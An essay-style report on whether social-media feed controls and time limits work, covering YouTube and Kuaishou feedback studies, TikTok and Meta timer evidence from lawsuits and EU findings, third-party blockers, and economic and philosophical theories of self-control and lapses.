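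The reply is fair but doesn't cover everything Mozilla found. In the control group, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" reduced this to about 0.1 percent, although YouTube's description implies it should be zero. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had gone back to the channel through a search, which might have led YouTube to recommend it again. Some of the remaining recommendations could therefore be feed relapses, though Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain them all.

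### Eleven percent or 88

"Not interested" appeared far more effective in a second YouTube audit, from August 2022, than in the first. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. Each account then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating a single method 40 times. The table compares the two studies.

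| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a watched or recommended video | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |

Mozilla's assistants judged whether one video was too similar to another, while Liu and colleagues counted how many of the top ten recommendations came from channels on the topic. If an account rejected one right-wing talk show and then got a very different one in its top ten, Liu and colleagues would still count the new show as political, but Mozilla's assistants might not count it as a bad recommendation.

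Differences between the users probably explain more of the gap. The automated accounts had only just acquired their interest, and those using "not interested" pressed it whenever the topic appeared on the homepage. Mozilla's volunteers had real viewing histories, rejected videos on many subjects, and may have kept watching videos like the ones they rejected. A few presses should have less effect on recommendations based on years of viewing than many presses have on recommendations based on 40 videos.

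Neither difference fully explains why the buttons ranked differently in the two studies. In the automated test, accounts that blocked channels still got the topic from channels they hadn't blocked, which may explain why "not interested" did better there. But Mozilla found blocking the most effective even when it counted only recommendations from other channels. The automated results are also fairly rough, because each combination of topic and method was tested with five accounts and 50 homepage recommendations.

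The results do suggest that YouTube's spokesperson understated the button's effect. After repeated presses, videos from the political right fell from 26 percent to 2 percent of homepage recommendations, and antitheist videos fell from 42 percent to 2 percent. Removing only individual videos would be unlikely to cause such large drops, because YouTube has plenty of similar videos to replace them.

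The 88 percent applies only to the homepage. Liu and colleagues also recorded the recommendations beside a video while it played, and none of the methods had a significant effect on those. The video was always on the unwanted topic, so the account was much like a viewer in the middle of a lapse. Earlier rejections may therefore help to keep betting clips off the homepage, but they may do little to stop more from being recommended once the viewer has opened one.

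Mozilla's results agree on this point, with a somewhat larger effect on the homepage than beside a video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube gives past feedback less weight beside a video because it can predict engagement better when it knows what the user is watching. YouTube hasn't published enough to confirm this.

Neither study tested feed relapse as the TikTok experiment did. The automated YouTube accounts never went back to watching the topic after rejecting it, and Mozilla didn't separate the volunteers who did from those who didn't.

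### How rarely people object

A control can only help people who use it, and many don't know these controls exist. When Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who use YouTube, an estimated 44 percent didn't know about "not interested". Of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it on them. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, below the 4.1 for "don't recommend channel", which even fewer people knew about.

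In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) measured how often people object to videos, using a month of Kuaishou records from spring 2022. Only about 29 percent of the sampled users had flagged any video by pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report". The researchers dropped everyone else and cleaned the data, which left 7,601 users. Of these, 60 percent had flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and 96 percent had flagged fewer than one in 100.

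The median user in the group watched 4,623 videos that month. At a rate below one in 1,000, that user would flag at most four of them. If the original sample of 27,000 is representative, only about one in nine Kuaishou users flags at least one video in 1,000.

So little explicit feedback is hard to interpret. Most people presumably skip a video they don't like rather than open a menu to reject it, and many of those 4,623 videos were probably fine. But this leaves a recommender with very few explicit rejections to weigh against thousands of views, and skipping may well be the only sign that a viewer wants to avoid a topic.

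People give more feedback when the button is easier to reach. On YouTube, volunteers who could see Mozilla's one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference wasn't statistically significant across all volunteers, because a few gave very large amounts of feedback. Among those who gave 50 pieces or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and that difference was significant. Even the lower rates are far above Kuaishou's, although Mozilla's volunteers were unusually motivated and Mozilla counted dislikes as feedback.

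Kuaishou didn't always act on the few rejections it got. About 8 percent of the users De Toni and colleagues studied saw a video again after flagging it. Because it was the same video, Kuaishou didn't need to guess what the user had meant. These repeats were uncommon, at roughly one in 1,000 of the cases in which a user saw any video again, and the data don't show why they happened.

The missing rejections would be hard to detect from viewing alone. In the same records, many flagged videos were skipped almost at once, but others were watched to the end, evidently before the user flagged them. The overall pattern of watching was much the same as for videos that nobody flagged.

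## How platforms treat time limits and app blockers

A viewer who can't get betting clips out of a feed can still limit the time they spend on it. If they use the platform's own timer rather than the phone's, the platform can record exactly when they go over the limit. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all offer such timers and promote them mainly as protection for teenagers.

Much of what the public knows about how well these tools work comes from regulators and courts. *Measuring Risk II* (2026), by KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, describes the yearly risk assessments that large platforms must publish under the European Union's Digital Services Act and the internal documents disclosed in American lawsuits. Most of the evidence below concerns teenagers, and there is far less on adults.

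### What happens when the time runs out

TikTok gives every user under 18 a daily limit of 60 minutes. A teenager who reaches the limit has to enter a passcode to keep watching, which TikTok calls "an active decision to extend that time" (Keenan, 2023, *New features for teens and families on TikTok*). Teenagers can opt out of the limit, but if they then spend more than 100 minutes on the app in a day, TikTok prompts them to set a limit of their own (TikTok's guide for parents, 2025).

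TikTok's limit is harder to bypass when a parent sets it. A teenager who reaches it can continue only if the parent shares a passcode, according to *New ways we're supporting parents and helping teens build balanced digital habits* (Presser, 2025). Parents can also block the app at times they choose.

Instagram's daily limit is only a reminder. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts* lists options from 15 minutes to two hours, and teenagers automatically get a reminder to close the app after 60 minutes. Those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen this setting, but they can presumably still ignore the reminder and keep scrolling. Instagram also has a separate reminder for long unbroken sessions, which users could dismiss by tapping "Done", according to its help page in 2024.

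YouTube has a timer for Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos. When the timer launched in October 2025, Android Authority reported that reaching the limit would pause the main Shorts feed until the next day, unless the user dismissed the message. Shorts would still appear elsewhere in the app. YouTube also has a break reminder that pauses the video until the user taps to continue.

| Tool | Who has it | At the limit | Way past it |
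|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily limit | Under-18s by default (60 minutes), adults by choice | A prompt interrupts viewing | A passcode, for teenagers |
| TikTok limit set by a parent | Teenagers whose parents set one | Viewing stops | A passcode from the parent |
| Instagram daily limit | Teenagers by default (60 minutes), adults by choice | A reminder to close the app | Keep scrolling |
| YouTube Shorts limit | Anyone who sets one | The Shorts feed pauses until the next day | Dismiss the message |
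| YouTube break reminder | Ages 13 to 17 by default, adults by choice | The video pauses | One tap |

A timer that resets easily can be weaker than it sounds. YouTube's *Take a break reminder* explains that the timer restarts if the user closes the app, switches devices or pauses a video for more than 30 minutes. A teenager with the default 60-minute setting could watch for two and a half hours without a reminder if they closed the app every 50 minutes.

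Which limits a platform offers also matters. In *Instagram just made it harder to limit your time on the app*, Vanian (2022) reported that Instagram had removed the 10-minute and 15-minute options, leaving 30 minutes as the lowest. Instagram's current page for teenagers lists the 15-minute option again. In the experiments by Silverman and colleagues, only the people who picked TikTok's lowest option cut their use, so the low settings may be the most worth keeping.

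YouTube has gone further in this direction with a Shorts feed limit that can be set to zero (*Set a Shorts feed limit*). It first offered the zero option to parents in January 2026 and later extended it to all accounts. MediaPost's *YouTube Lets Users Remove Shorts From Its Home Feed Via Timer Setting* describes the option as taking Shorts off the home feed entirely, which makes it more like a format filter than a timer. For the viewer avoiding betting clips, it would remove short cooking lessons from the home feed along with the short betting clips.

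A default limit is also different from a self-imposed one. A teenager who never asked for TikTok's 60-minute limit isn't breaking a resolution by entering the passcode, so this isn't a lapse. Another teenager may have welcomed the limit and may regret overriding it. To learn from overrides, TikTok would first have to separate the limits people chose from those it set for them.

### A minute and a half

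TikTok tested its 60-minute prompt and found that it barely changed how long teenagers spent on the app. The result became public by accident in October 2024, when Kentucky and other states that had investigated TikTok sued the company. Kentucky's lawyers had blacked out the internal material in their complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could still copy and paste the text. A judge then sealed the whole complaint. Only journalists' accounts remain public, and they describe documents that the state's lawyers had picked to support their case.

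Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), *States probed TikTok for years* and the Associated Press account all report that teenagers averaged 108.5 minutes a day on TikTok without the prompt and about 107 with it. This is a fall of 1.4 percent. None of the accounts gives the number of teenagers or the margin of error, so the true effect could be zero or somewhat larger than 1.4 percent.

If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, average use would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, so the prompt achieved at most about 3 percent of the reduction that full compliance would have produced. The equivalent figure in the 2020 phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues was roughly 40 percent, even though most participants could snooze their limits. The comparison is rough because those participants were adults who had volunteered to set limits, while the teenagers got theirs automatically. But it suggests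 that putting a limit on everyone's account does little by itself.

Kentucky argues that TikTok never meant the prompt to have much effect. According to the Associated Press report *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, carried by ABC News, TikTok had three measures of success for the tool. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention.

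TikTok could defend a timer that doesn't reduce use. Its public announcement emphasized awareness and active decisions, and a teenager who sees the prompt, thinks about it and carries on has made such a decision. It would be harder to defend what Kentucky alleges, which is that TikTok planned to revisit the design if teenagers cut their use by more than 10 percent, or about 11 minutes a day. Kentucky also claims that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the tool only on condition that it had a minimal effect on TikTok's "core metrics". Under the alleged plan, TikTok would have revisited the design of a tool as effective as the limits in the 2020 experiment, which cut use by 16 percent.

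Louisville Public Media (2024) quotes the complaint as saying that use fell by far less than TikTok had expected and accepted, and that the company still did not try to make the tool more effective. This fits with the 10 percent threshold, since TikTok had apparently been willing to lose up to 11 minutes of use and lost only a minute and a half.

TikTok's spokesperson, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He said TikTok had introduced default time limits voluntarily, and he criticized news organizations for publishing sealed material. In the remarks the press quoted, he did not dispute the figures of 108.5 and 107 minutes.

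TikTok has since changed its tools, so the old test can't show how well the new ones work. Users under 16 who are on the app after 10 p.m. now get a full-screen interruption with calming music, and those who continue get a second one that TikTok describes as "harder to dismiss". Presser reports that in pilot countries "the vast majority of teens" kept the reminder on. Teens could leave it on and still dismiss it every night, so this measures whether they tolerate the reminder rather than whether it works.

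### Few teenagers turned the reminder on

In 2021, Instagram introduced Take a Break, an optional message suggesting a pause after a set period of scrolling. Almost nobody used it, although Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in a blog post that year that more than 90 percent of the teenagers who set the reminder kept it on.

The share of teenagers who used the reminder became public in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8 percent of teenagers used it. Mosseri agreed that Meta had never disclosed this. If nine in ten of those teenagers kept the reminder, it was active for about 16 in every 1,000 teenagers.

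George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's teen well-being team, testified to a much lower figure, 0.165 percent, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. The two numbers probably come from different dates or count different groups. With either one, a high retention rate among users who had sought out the tool was weak evidence about teenagers in general. TikTok's announcement that a prompt had increased the use of its screen-time tools by 234 percent has the same weakness. An increase of that size from 1.8 percent would bring the share to only 6 percent.

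Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that Take a Break was "designed to fail". He objected that it was optional and that users could easily dismiss it. He compared it to an airbag that drivers would have to turn on every time they got into the car (Fortune, 2026).

According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, Volichenko also testified that when he brought up the low numbers, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta against coming lawsuits. This is one former employee's account. Mosseri said the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". The Jerusalem Post reports that he denied Instagram had stalled before making the feature a default for teenagers in September 2024.

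Mosseri also called the low uptake "entirely moot" once the reminder was on by default. That answers Béjar's first objection but not his second. A default means more teenagers see the reminder, but TikTok's test suggests that this can have little effect on how much they watch.

The day after Mosseri's testimony, Meta settled with most American states for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement, which needed a judge's approval, goes beyond reminders. Meta describes a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, which a teenager can turn off only with a parent's permission, and a block on both apps' feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. If Meta detects that a teenager has several accounts, time on all of them counts toward the limit.

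KTVU's *See list* also describes mandatory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. The California Attorney General's office says the two-hour limit will drop to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Platformer reports that if they don't, the limit will last five years rather than ten.

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", which gave it a reason to want its competitors to join. The 2020 experiment partly supports this claim, since other apps on the phone took up about half the time that adults' limits had saved. The other half was a net reduction in phone use, though the reduction would be smaller for teenagers if they switch apps more readily than those adults did.

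Even so, the new limit isn't self-imposed, so designers should be careful about what a recommender infers from it. It can't conclude that a teenager wanted to stop because they stopped at two hours, or that they gave up a resolution because a parent lifted the limit.

There is less evidence about YouTube. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, quotes unsealed documents in *YouTube Addiction Inc* (2026). In one, members of YouTube's youth product team wrote that the company was behind most popular social media platforms in "app level time limits". The group also says that strategy documents from 2019 include an admission that pursuing daily use was incompatible with digital well-being, but this is the group's own summary. YouTube has since added the Shorts timer and made its reminders for teenagers fill the screen.

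On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube was negligent in the design or operation of its platform and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming a plaintiff known as K.G.M. The questions on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) cover the platform's design or operation in general, so the verdict is poor evidence about whether YouTube's reminders work.

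### The European Commission's objections

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, and in 2026 it criticized the time tools of both TikTok and Meta. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 6, 2026), it wrote that TikTok's time tools did not seem to help users control their use because they were "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". It also considered parental controls weak, because parents need time and skill to set them up.

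The Commission also objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. TikTok could see these signs in its ordinary logs. A recommender can count a viewer's tenth visit of the evening as a success even if that visit is a lapse, but the Commission wants TikTok to treat such visits as a possible warning.

On July 10, the European Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the platforms' time tools "can be easily dismissed" and do not meaningfully reduce use. The Commission explicitly included the tools that are on by default for teenagers, so it evidently did not think the 2024 change of default had solved the problem.

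In both cases, the Commission suggested effective "screen time breaks" and changes to the recommender. It asked for Meta's recommender to become "less engagement-oriented". I think it was right to suggest both, because a firmer timer reduces how long someone watches, but if the recommender keeps learning from engagement in the same way, the remaining minutes can still be full of whatever the viewer lapsed into.

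The Commission says it drew on internal data, company documents, scientific research and interviews with experts. Its announcements don't include measurements of the tools' effects, so its conclusion is hard for outsiders to check. The Kentucky figures support that conclusion, but they come from an older version of one company's tool.

TikTok called the Commission's findings against it "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Lexology Pro, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026). Meta also rejects the findings against it (Le360, *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram’s ‘addictive’ features*). The findings are preliminary, and the Commission said in each case that they do not prejudge the outcome. Meta can examine the evidence and reply in writing before the Commission decides. A final decision against either company can bring a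 fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Tools that outsiders make

People who find these timers too weak can use other companies' tools. A platform has little control over a blocker that works through the phone's own settings, because the blocker doesn't interact with the user's account. The platform can more easily interfere with a tool that changes something inside the account.

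The best-known example is Unfollow Everything, a browser extension by the British developer Louis Barclay. Facebook already let people unfollow friends, groups and pages while staying connected to them, but only one at a time. Barclay's extension automatically unfollowed all of them. This left the feed nearly empty, though users could still choose to visit a friend's page or return to a group's discussion.

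In 2021, Facebook's lawyers sent Barclay a letter demanding that he withdraw the extension, and Facebook disabled his accounts. He took the extension down rather than risk an expensive lawsuit. He described this in a Slate essay, *Facebook Banned Me for Life Because I Help People Use It Less*.

Facebook's main objection was that its terms of service forbid people to automate actions on the site without permission. Security is a serious reason for such a rule. An extension that can act inside a logged-in account may also be able to read private messages or copy information about friends who never agreed to it. A harmless extension can become harmful after an update or a sale. To Facebook, thousands of rapid unfollows may also look like the work of a hijacked account.

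These reasons justify checking such a tool more than banning it. Unfollow Everything automated something Facebook let users do by hand, and Facebook could have removed most of the security risk by offering its own button to do the same thing. That button would also have made the feed much easier to leave, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much security mattered to the decision.

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planned a successor, Unfollow Everything 2.0, which would also let users opt in to a study of how the feed affected them. In May 2024, before releasing it, he and lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute asked a federal court in California to declare that Meta could not successfully sue him for the release.

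Zuckerman's argument rested on Section 230, the American law best known for protecting platforms from liability for what their users post. A less familiar part protects those who give people the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. Zuckerman argued that this part covers a tool for emptying one's own feed. Meta replied that the case was premature because the tool didn't exist yet. In November 2024 the judge dismissed the case for that reason, without deciding whether Section 230 covers such a tool, and left Zuckerman free to sue again.

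Developers may therefore have to build, and perhaps release, a tool before a court will rule on whether they are allowed to. For users, this means the third-party tools least likely to face legal trouble are those that block the whole app.

### Messages to people who stay away

Someone who keeps to a limit by staying off an app may look like a departing customer in the company's statistics. Companies commonly send such people "win-back" messages. In *Facebook Really Wants You to Come Back* (Bloomberg, 2018), Sarah Frier reported that Facebook was sending frequent emails and texts to people who had been logging in less. Facebook's page for deactivating an account also once showed users pictures of their friends and said those friends would miss them.

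These examples are old, and they don't show that Facebook singled out people who were trying to cut back. But even an untargeted rule that sends a message after a week without a visit will reach people who deleted the app to stop themselves using it, along with people who have lost interest or are on holiday. For those trying to stop, the message encourages a lapse. If they return, the message looks like a success, and a system that learns which messages bring people back would be more likely to send it again.

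Platforms hold back some notifications from teenagers. TikTok stops push notifications at 9 p.m. for ages 13 to 15 and at 10 p.m. for ages 16 and 17, according to Keenan's announcement. Instagram mutes notifications for teenagers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The settlement with the states extends the muting to school hours, with exceptions for direct messages and for security and safety alerts.

All these rules depend on the time of day rather than on the user's own limit. Neither TikTok's announcement nor Instagram's page for teenagers describes notifications stopping when someone reaches their daily limit. A teenager who used up 60 minutes by 5 p.m. might therefore get a notification at 6 p.m. inviting them back to an app they have just been told to close. Platforms could mute notifications until the limit resets, which would be a simple change and wouldn't require them to work out what users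 really want.

### What happens to an override

In November 2025, TikTok introduced badges for users who set a daily limit and stick to it, and another reward for staying off the app at night over eight weeks (TikTok, 2025). TikTok has to track who succeeds to award these, so it has a record of the evenings when these users kept to their limits. It lacks that record when an outside blocker enforces the limit.

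TikTok presents the badges as an alternative to restrictive approaches, which it says can be "punitive and counterproductive". The number of people who abandon strict blockers gives this some support. The badges might also increase the penalty for a lapse, since the user loses that day's badge, but TikTok has reported only that more people return to the new wellness page than to the old settings menu.

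None of the public evidence described here shows that TikTok, Meta or YouTube uses overrides of a time limit as a training signal, either as a sign of strong interest or as a reason to give less weight to what the user watched next. The closest allegation is Kentucky's, that TikTok tracks how long young users watch and how many use the app each day, and feeds this information to its algorithm. That allegation concerns viewing in general and doesn't establish whether the algorithm treats viewing differently after a user enters a passcode to continue.

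The recommender most likely doesn't use information from the timer. Different teams probably run the two systems, and views after a user overrides the limit would enter the training data as ordinary views unless someone had decided to label them. This is an inference from how such systems usually work, and a company could have connected the two without announcing it.

An audit could test part of this with the method Kaplan and colleagues used for "not interested". Researchers could copy one account into two, set a daily limit on only one, and play the same ten betting clips on both at the same time of day, after entering the passcode to override the limit on the limited account. If the feeds differed more than chance would explain across many pairs, the override or the limit itself would be affecting recommendations. If they didn't, the platform would probably be treating a view after a broken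 limit like any other.

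## What a limit reveals, and whether it outranks a lapse

Whether platforms would be right to treat a view after a broken limit like any other view depends on what the limit showed about the user and whether the lapse cancels it. Economists have several theories of why people restrict their own choices, but economists and philosophers disagree about whether an earlier choice deserves more respect than a later one.

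### A planner and a series of doers

Shefrin and Thaler pointed out in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978) that people often restrict their own options, although the usual theory of choice gives them no reason to. One of their examples is the Christmas club, a savings account that for many years paid no interest. People used it anyway because it kept them from spending the money before the holidays.

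To explain this, Shefrin and Thaler treat a person as a small organization with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer decides what the person consumes in its period and cares only about that period. The planner cares about every period but can act only by influencing the doers, for example by limiting their options. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed this model among Thaler's contributions when it awarded him the economics prize.

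A change in preferences isn't enough to make such limits sensible. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who shops for dinner at three in the afternoon. He would rather have fish at that point, but he knows he will want meat by dinnertime. He has no reason to buy fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. By contrast, someone who always orders too much in restaurants because they are hungry and can smell the kitchen would do well to phone in the order at three, since they recognize that their evening judgment is biased.

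Someone who sets a limit is therefore more like the restaurant customer than the man with the fish. They expect to want something later and consider that desire a mistake. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes two travelers who know they will want to watch the late movie. One makes sure the hotel room has a television, and the other asks for a room without one. A recommender could correctly predict that either would watch the movie if a television were there, but only their requests to the hotel show that they want different things.

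### The price of resisting

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, put the value of such a request into a formula. They consider a person who chooses a menu of options in advance and then picks one option from it later:

Value of a menu = max(u + v) − max(v)

Here u is how much the person values an option when planning, and v is how tempting it is at the moment of choice. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. The formula then subtracts the v of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not the person picks it.

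Suppose someone can spend the evening reading, with u = 3 and v = 0, or on a feed, with u = 1 and v = 4. The feed has the higher total (5 versus 3), so they open it, and the menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1. If they block the feed, only reading remains, and the menu is worth 3 − 0 = 3.

Now make the feed less tempting, with v = 1.5. Its total falls to 2.5, so the person reads.

| What is available | What the person does | Value of the evening |
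|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Reads | 3 |
| Reading and a mildly tempting feed (v = 1.5) | Reads, with an effort | 1.5 |
| Reading and a very tempting feed (v = 4) | Opens the feed | 1 |

Blocking the mildly tempting feed would raise the value of the evening from 1.5 to 3, even though the person reads either way, because they would no longer have to resist the feed. The loss from resisting grows with the temptation, v, until v reaches 2, when the person is about to give in. Someone who barely resists at v = 1.9 has an evening worth 1.1, hardly better than giving in.

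By this formula, a block may spare someone the effort of resisting every night even if they never try to get past it, but the platform might conclude that they didn't need it. A platform could also misread a tempting clip that the user scrolls past. In Anwar and colleagues' model, the clip does harm only if the user picks it, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's, refusing it also takes effort, even though the log might show only a quick skip.

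The formula counts only the single most tempting option, so ten equally tempting clips are no worse than one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation might grow with the number of options, or vary at random, but they exclude both possibilities to keep the theory close to the standard one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the underlying assumption is too restrictive. They are probably right about feeds, which offer one tempting clip after another.

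A more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes the limit deserves priority, so it can't show that it does. When temptation is overwhelming, Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts the same behavior as an older one by the economist Robert Strotz, in which the person's preferences change between planning and acting. But the theories differ on whether a block helps. In Strotz's theory, a block benefits the earlier self but harms the later one, so there is no clear gain, while in Gul and Pesendorfer's there is one person throughout, who is plainly better off. Behavior that fits both theories can't show which conclusion to accept.

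### Limits that mean something else

People also set limits for reasons that have little to do with temptation. They may find a timer in the settings and try it out of curiosity, to see whether 30 minutes is enough, or set one because a partner complained. They may also misjudge what they are agreeing to. If a user never cared much about the limit, breaking it is weak evidence of an inner struggle.

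Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found evidence that such motives are common. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer couldn't pay more, so the usual explanation for choosing it is that people want to push themselves to exercise. Of the participants, 49 percent chose it. When the target was eight visits, 64 percent did, and when it was 16, 32 percent did.

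The researchers then made the opposite offer, in which people got the $80 only if they visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, depending on the target. It is hard to see why so many gym members would want help staying away from the gym, and nobody needs help with both going more and going less. Yet nearly half of those who took the contract for more visits also took the one for fewer visits at the same target.

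Inattention doesn't explain this. When Carrera and colleagues excluded people who had failed attention or comprehension checks or chosen a plainly worse option, demand for the contracts for fewer visits fell only from 31 to 30 percent. People who expected to exercise a lot rated themselves less likely to meet the terms of those contracts, so they apparently understood them. The researchers think many people misjudged what the offers were worth or felt they ought to accept.

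A separate measure shows that the participants did want help to exercise more. Someone who expects to visit eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. Any value above that shows how much they want the added incentive to exercise. On average, participants would have paid between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit they could get themselves to make.

But this measure barely predicted who took a contract. The researchers first showed some participants their past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate how often they will come. This raised the measure of wanting help but reduced demand for the contracts for more visits by eight percentage points. A person who expects to miss the target also expects to lose $80, so sophisticated people may decline. Naive people may sign up because they are sure they will succeed. Among those who took a contract for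 more visits, 35 percent missed the target.

People's choice of a contract also didn't predict whether it would affect them. When Carrera and colleagues assigned the 12-visit contract at random, it added 3.5 visits for people who had wanted it and 4.0 for people who had turned it down.

These results come from one gym and one kind of contract. A phone limit usually carries no penalty, which gives sophisticated users less reason to avoid it but also makes it easier to set without much thought. Time helps separate serious limits from careless ones, as it did in the 2020 phone experiment. But users can keep a limit out of inertia if it never gets in their way, so the best evidence that a limit is serious is that the user keeps it even though it repeatedly interrupts them.

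A sincere limit can also fail because it is too weak. In a savings experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income clients chose their own savings plans and penalties for falling behind, but 55 percent defaulted. *When Commitment Fails* suggests that the penalties may have been too low to overcome the clients' self-control problems. If so, the defaults are not evidence about whether the clients wanted to save.

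### The case for counting lapses

Suppose that the limit was sincere. There is still a respectable argument that a platform should go by the lapse:

1. A platform should serve what its users want.
2. People's choices show what they want.
3. A lapse is a choice, which the user makes later than the limit and with fuller knowledge of the moment.

So when a limit and a lapse conflict, the lapse is the better guide. This argument is appealing partly because it keeps companies from deciding which of their users' wants are respectable. A platform that discounted whatever people felt slightly guilty about watching would fail to recommend a lot of good comedy.

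The widely accepted principle that a platform should serve what its users want is hard to apply to the viewer with the betting clips, who wants two incompatible things. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire for a drug, from second-order desires, which concern the desires a person wants to have or act on. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, while a willing addict has no objection to it. On Thursday night the viewer wanted the clips but also wanted not to be the sort of person who gives in to them.

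A second-order desire does not necessarily have more authority than a first-order one, because it can come from guilt or a wish to please others. Someone who grew up believing that all card games are sinful might be better off giving up that belief than giving up card games.

Lever's (2021) master's thesis finds Frankfurt's idea in the economist Robert Sugden's test for self-control problems. The person has to acknowledge both desires while still tempted, and the second-order desire has to be one they would endorse in circumstances that can be specified independently. The test is demanding because a viewer would have to admit to wanting to stop while in the middle of the tenth clip.

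### Choices made under a cue

Bernheim and Rangel (2005) report in *From neuroscience to public policy* that addicts sometimes describe taking a drug as a mistake even while they are taking it. They use this and other evidence to argue that choices don't always show what people want.

In their account, the brain has a fast system that learns which actions bring quick rewards in which surroundings, and slower reasoning that can override it. For most goods, the fast system learns from the rewards people actually get. Addictive drugs also act on it directly, so the urge to take the drug may not match the benefit of taking it. A cue, such as the street where someone used to buy heroin, can then set off an urge that reasoning fails to stop.

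Bernheim and Rangel cite figures showing that about 70 percent of American smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely. Forty-one percent had stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7 percent had stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Their smoking alone would suggest that almost all of them wanted to continue.

In *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), an early draft of the theory, Bernheim and Rangel state explicitly that cues change how the brain represents a decision without changing the underlying preferences. The psychologists Berridge and Aldridge similarly distinguish the utility that drives a decision from the utility a person experiences afterward, and argue that cue-triggered cravings act on the first. A recommender's log mostly records decisions, so it could show a strong pull toward betting clips whether or not the viewer enjoyed them.

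How far this applies to feeds is uncertain. Videos don't act on the brain as heroin does, and Bernheim and Rangel note only some debate about whether television and internet use can be clinically addictive. They also stress that acting on impulse is often fine, because the fast system is usually right. A viewer who opens a funny clip without thinking and laughs at it has made no mistake. But cues are especially relevant to feeds because the platform decides when to show the clip that tempts the viewer, and then records the response as a choice.

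If some choices are mistakes, someone has to decide which ones. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a welfare standard that avoids this by never overruling a choice. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. The viewer picks clips over sleep on some nights and sleep over clips on others, so the standard doesn't rank them. But if the viewer always picks match highlights over betting tips, at any hour, it ranks highlights as better for that viewer.

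To rank clips against sleep, we would need a reason to set some of the viewer's choices aside, such as evidence that a cue had impaired them. Going by the lapse is hard to call neutral, because it also sets choices aside, namely the limit and all the nights when the viewer went to bed.

### What the later self knows

The viewer knew things on Thursday night that they couldn't have known on Monday, such as how hard the day had been and how good the clips were. People who make plans often underestimate how hard they will be to keep. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling recalls seeing a film about an Antarctic expedition as a boy and resolving to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He was warm when he decided this. He would wake up cold in the night, curse his earlier self for removing the blanket, and resolve to put it back the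 next day. But by the next bedtime he was warm again, and he left it off.

Schelling remarks that "it's easy to be brave when the danger is remote". Someone who sets a strict cap over breakfast isn't lonely or bored at the time, and may have little idea how much they will want company at midnight.

However, a viewer who knows more about the moment doesn't necessarily know more about the choice. On Thursday night the viewer feels the pull of the clips but not Friday's tiredness, and on Monday morning it may be the other way around, so at each time the viewer is a good judge of only part of what is at stake.

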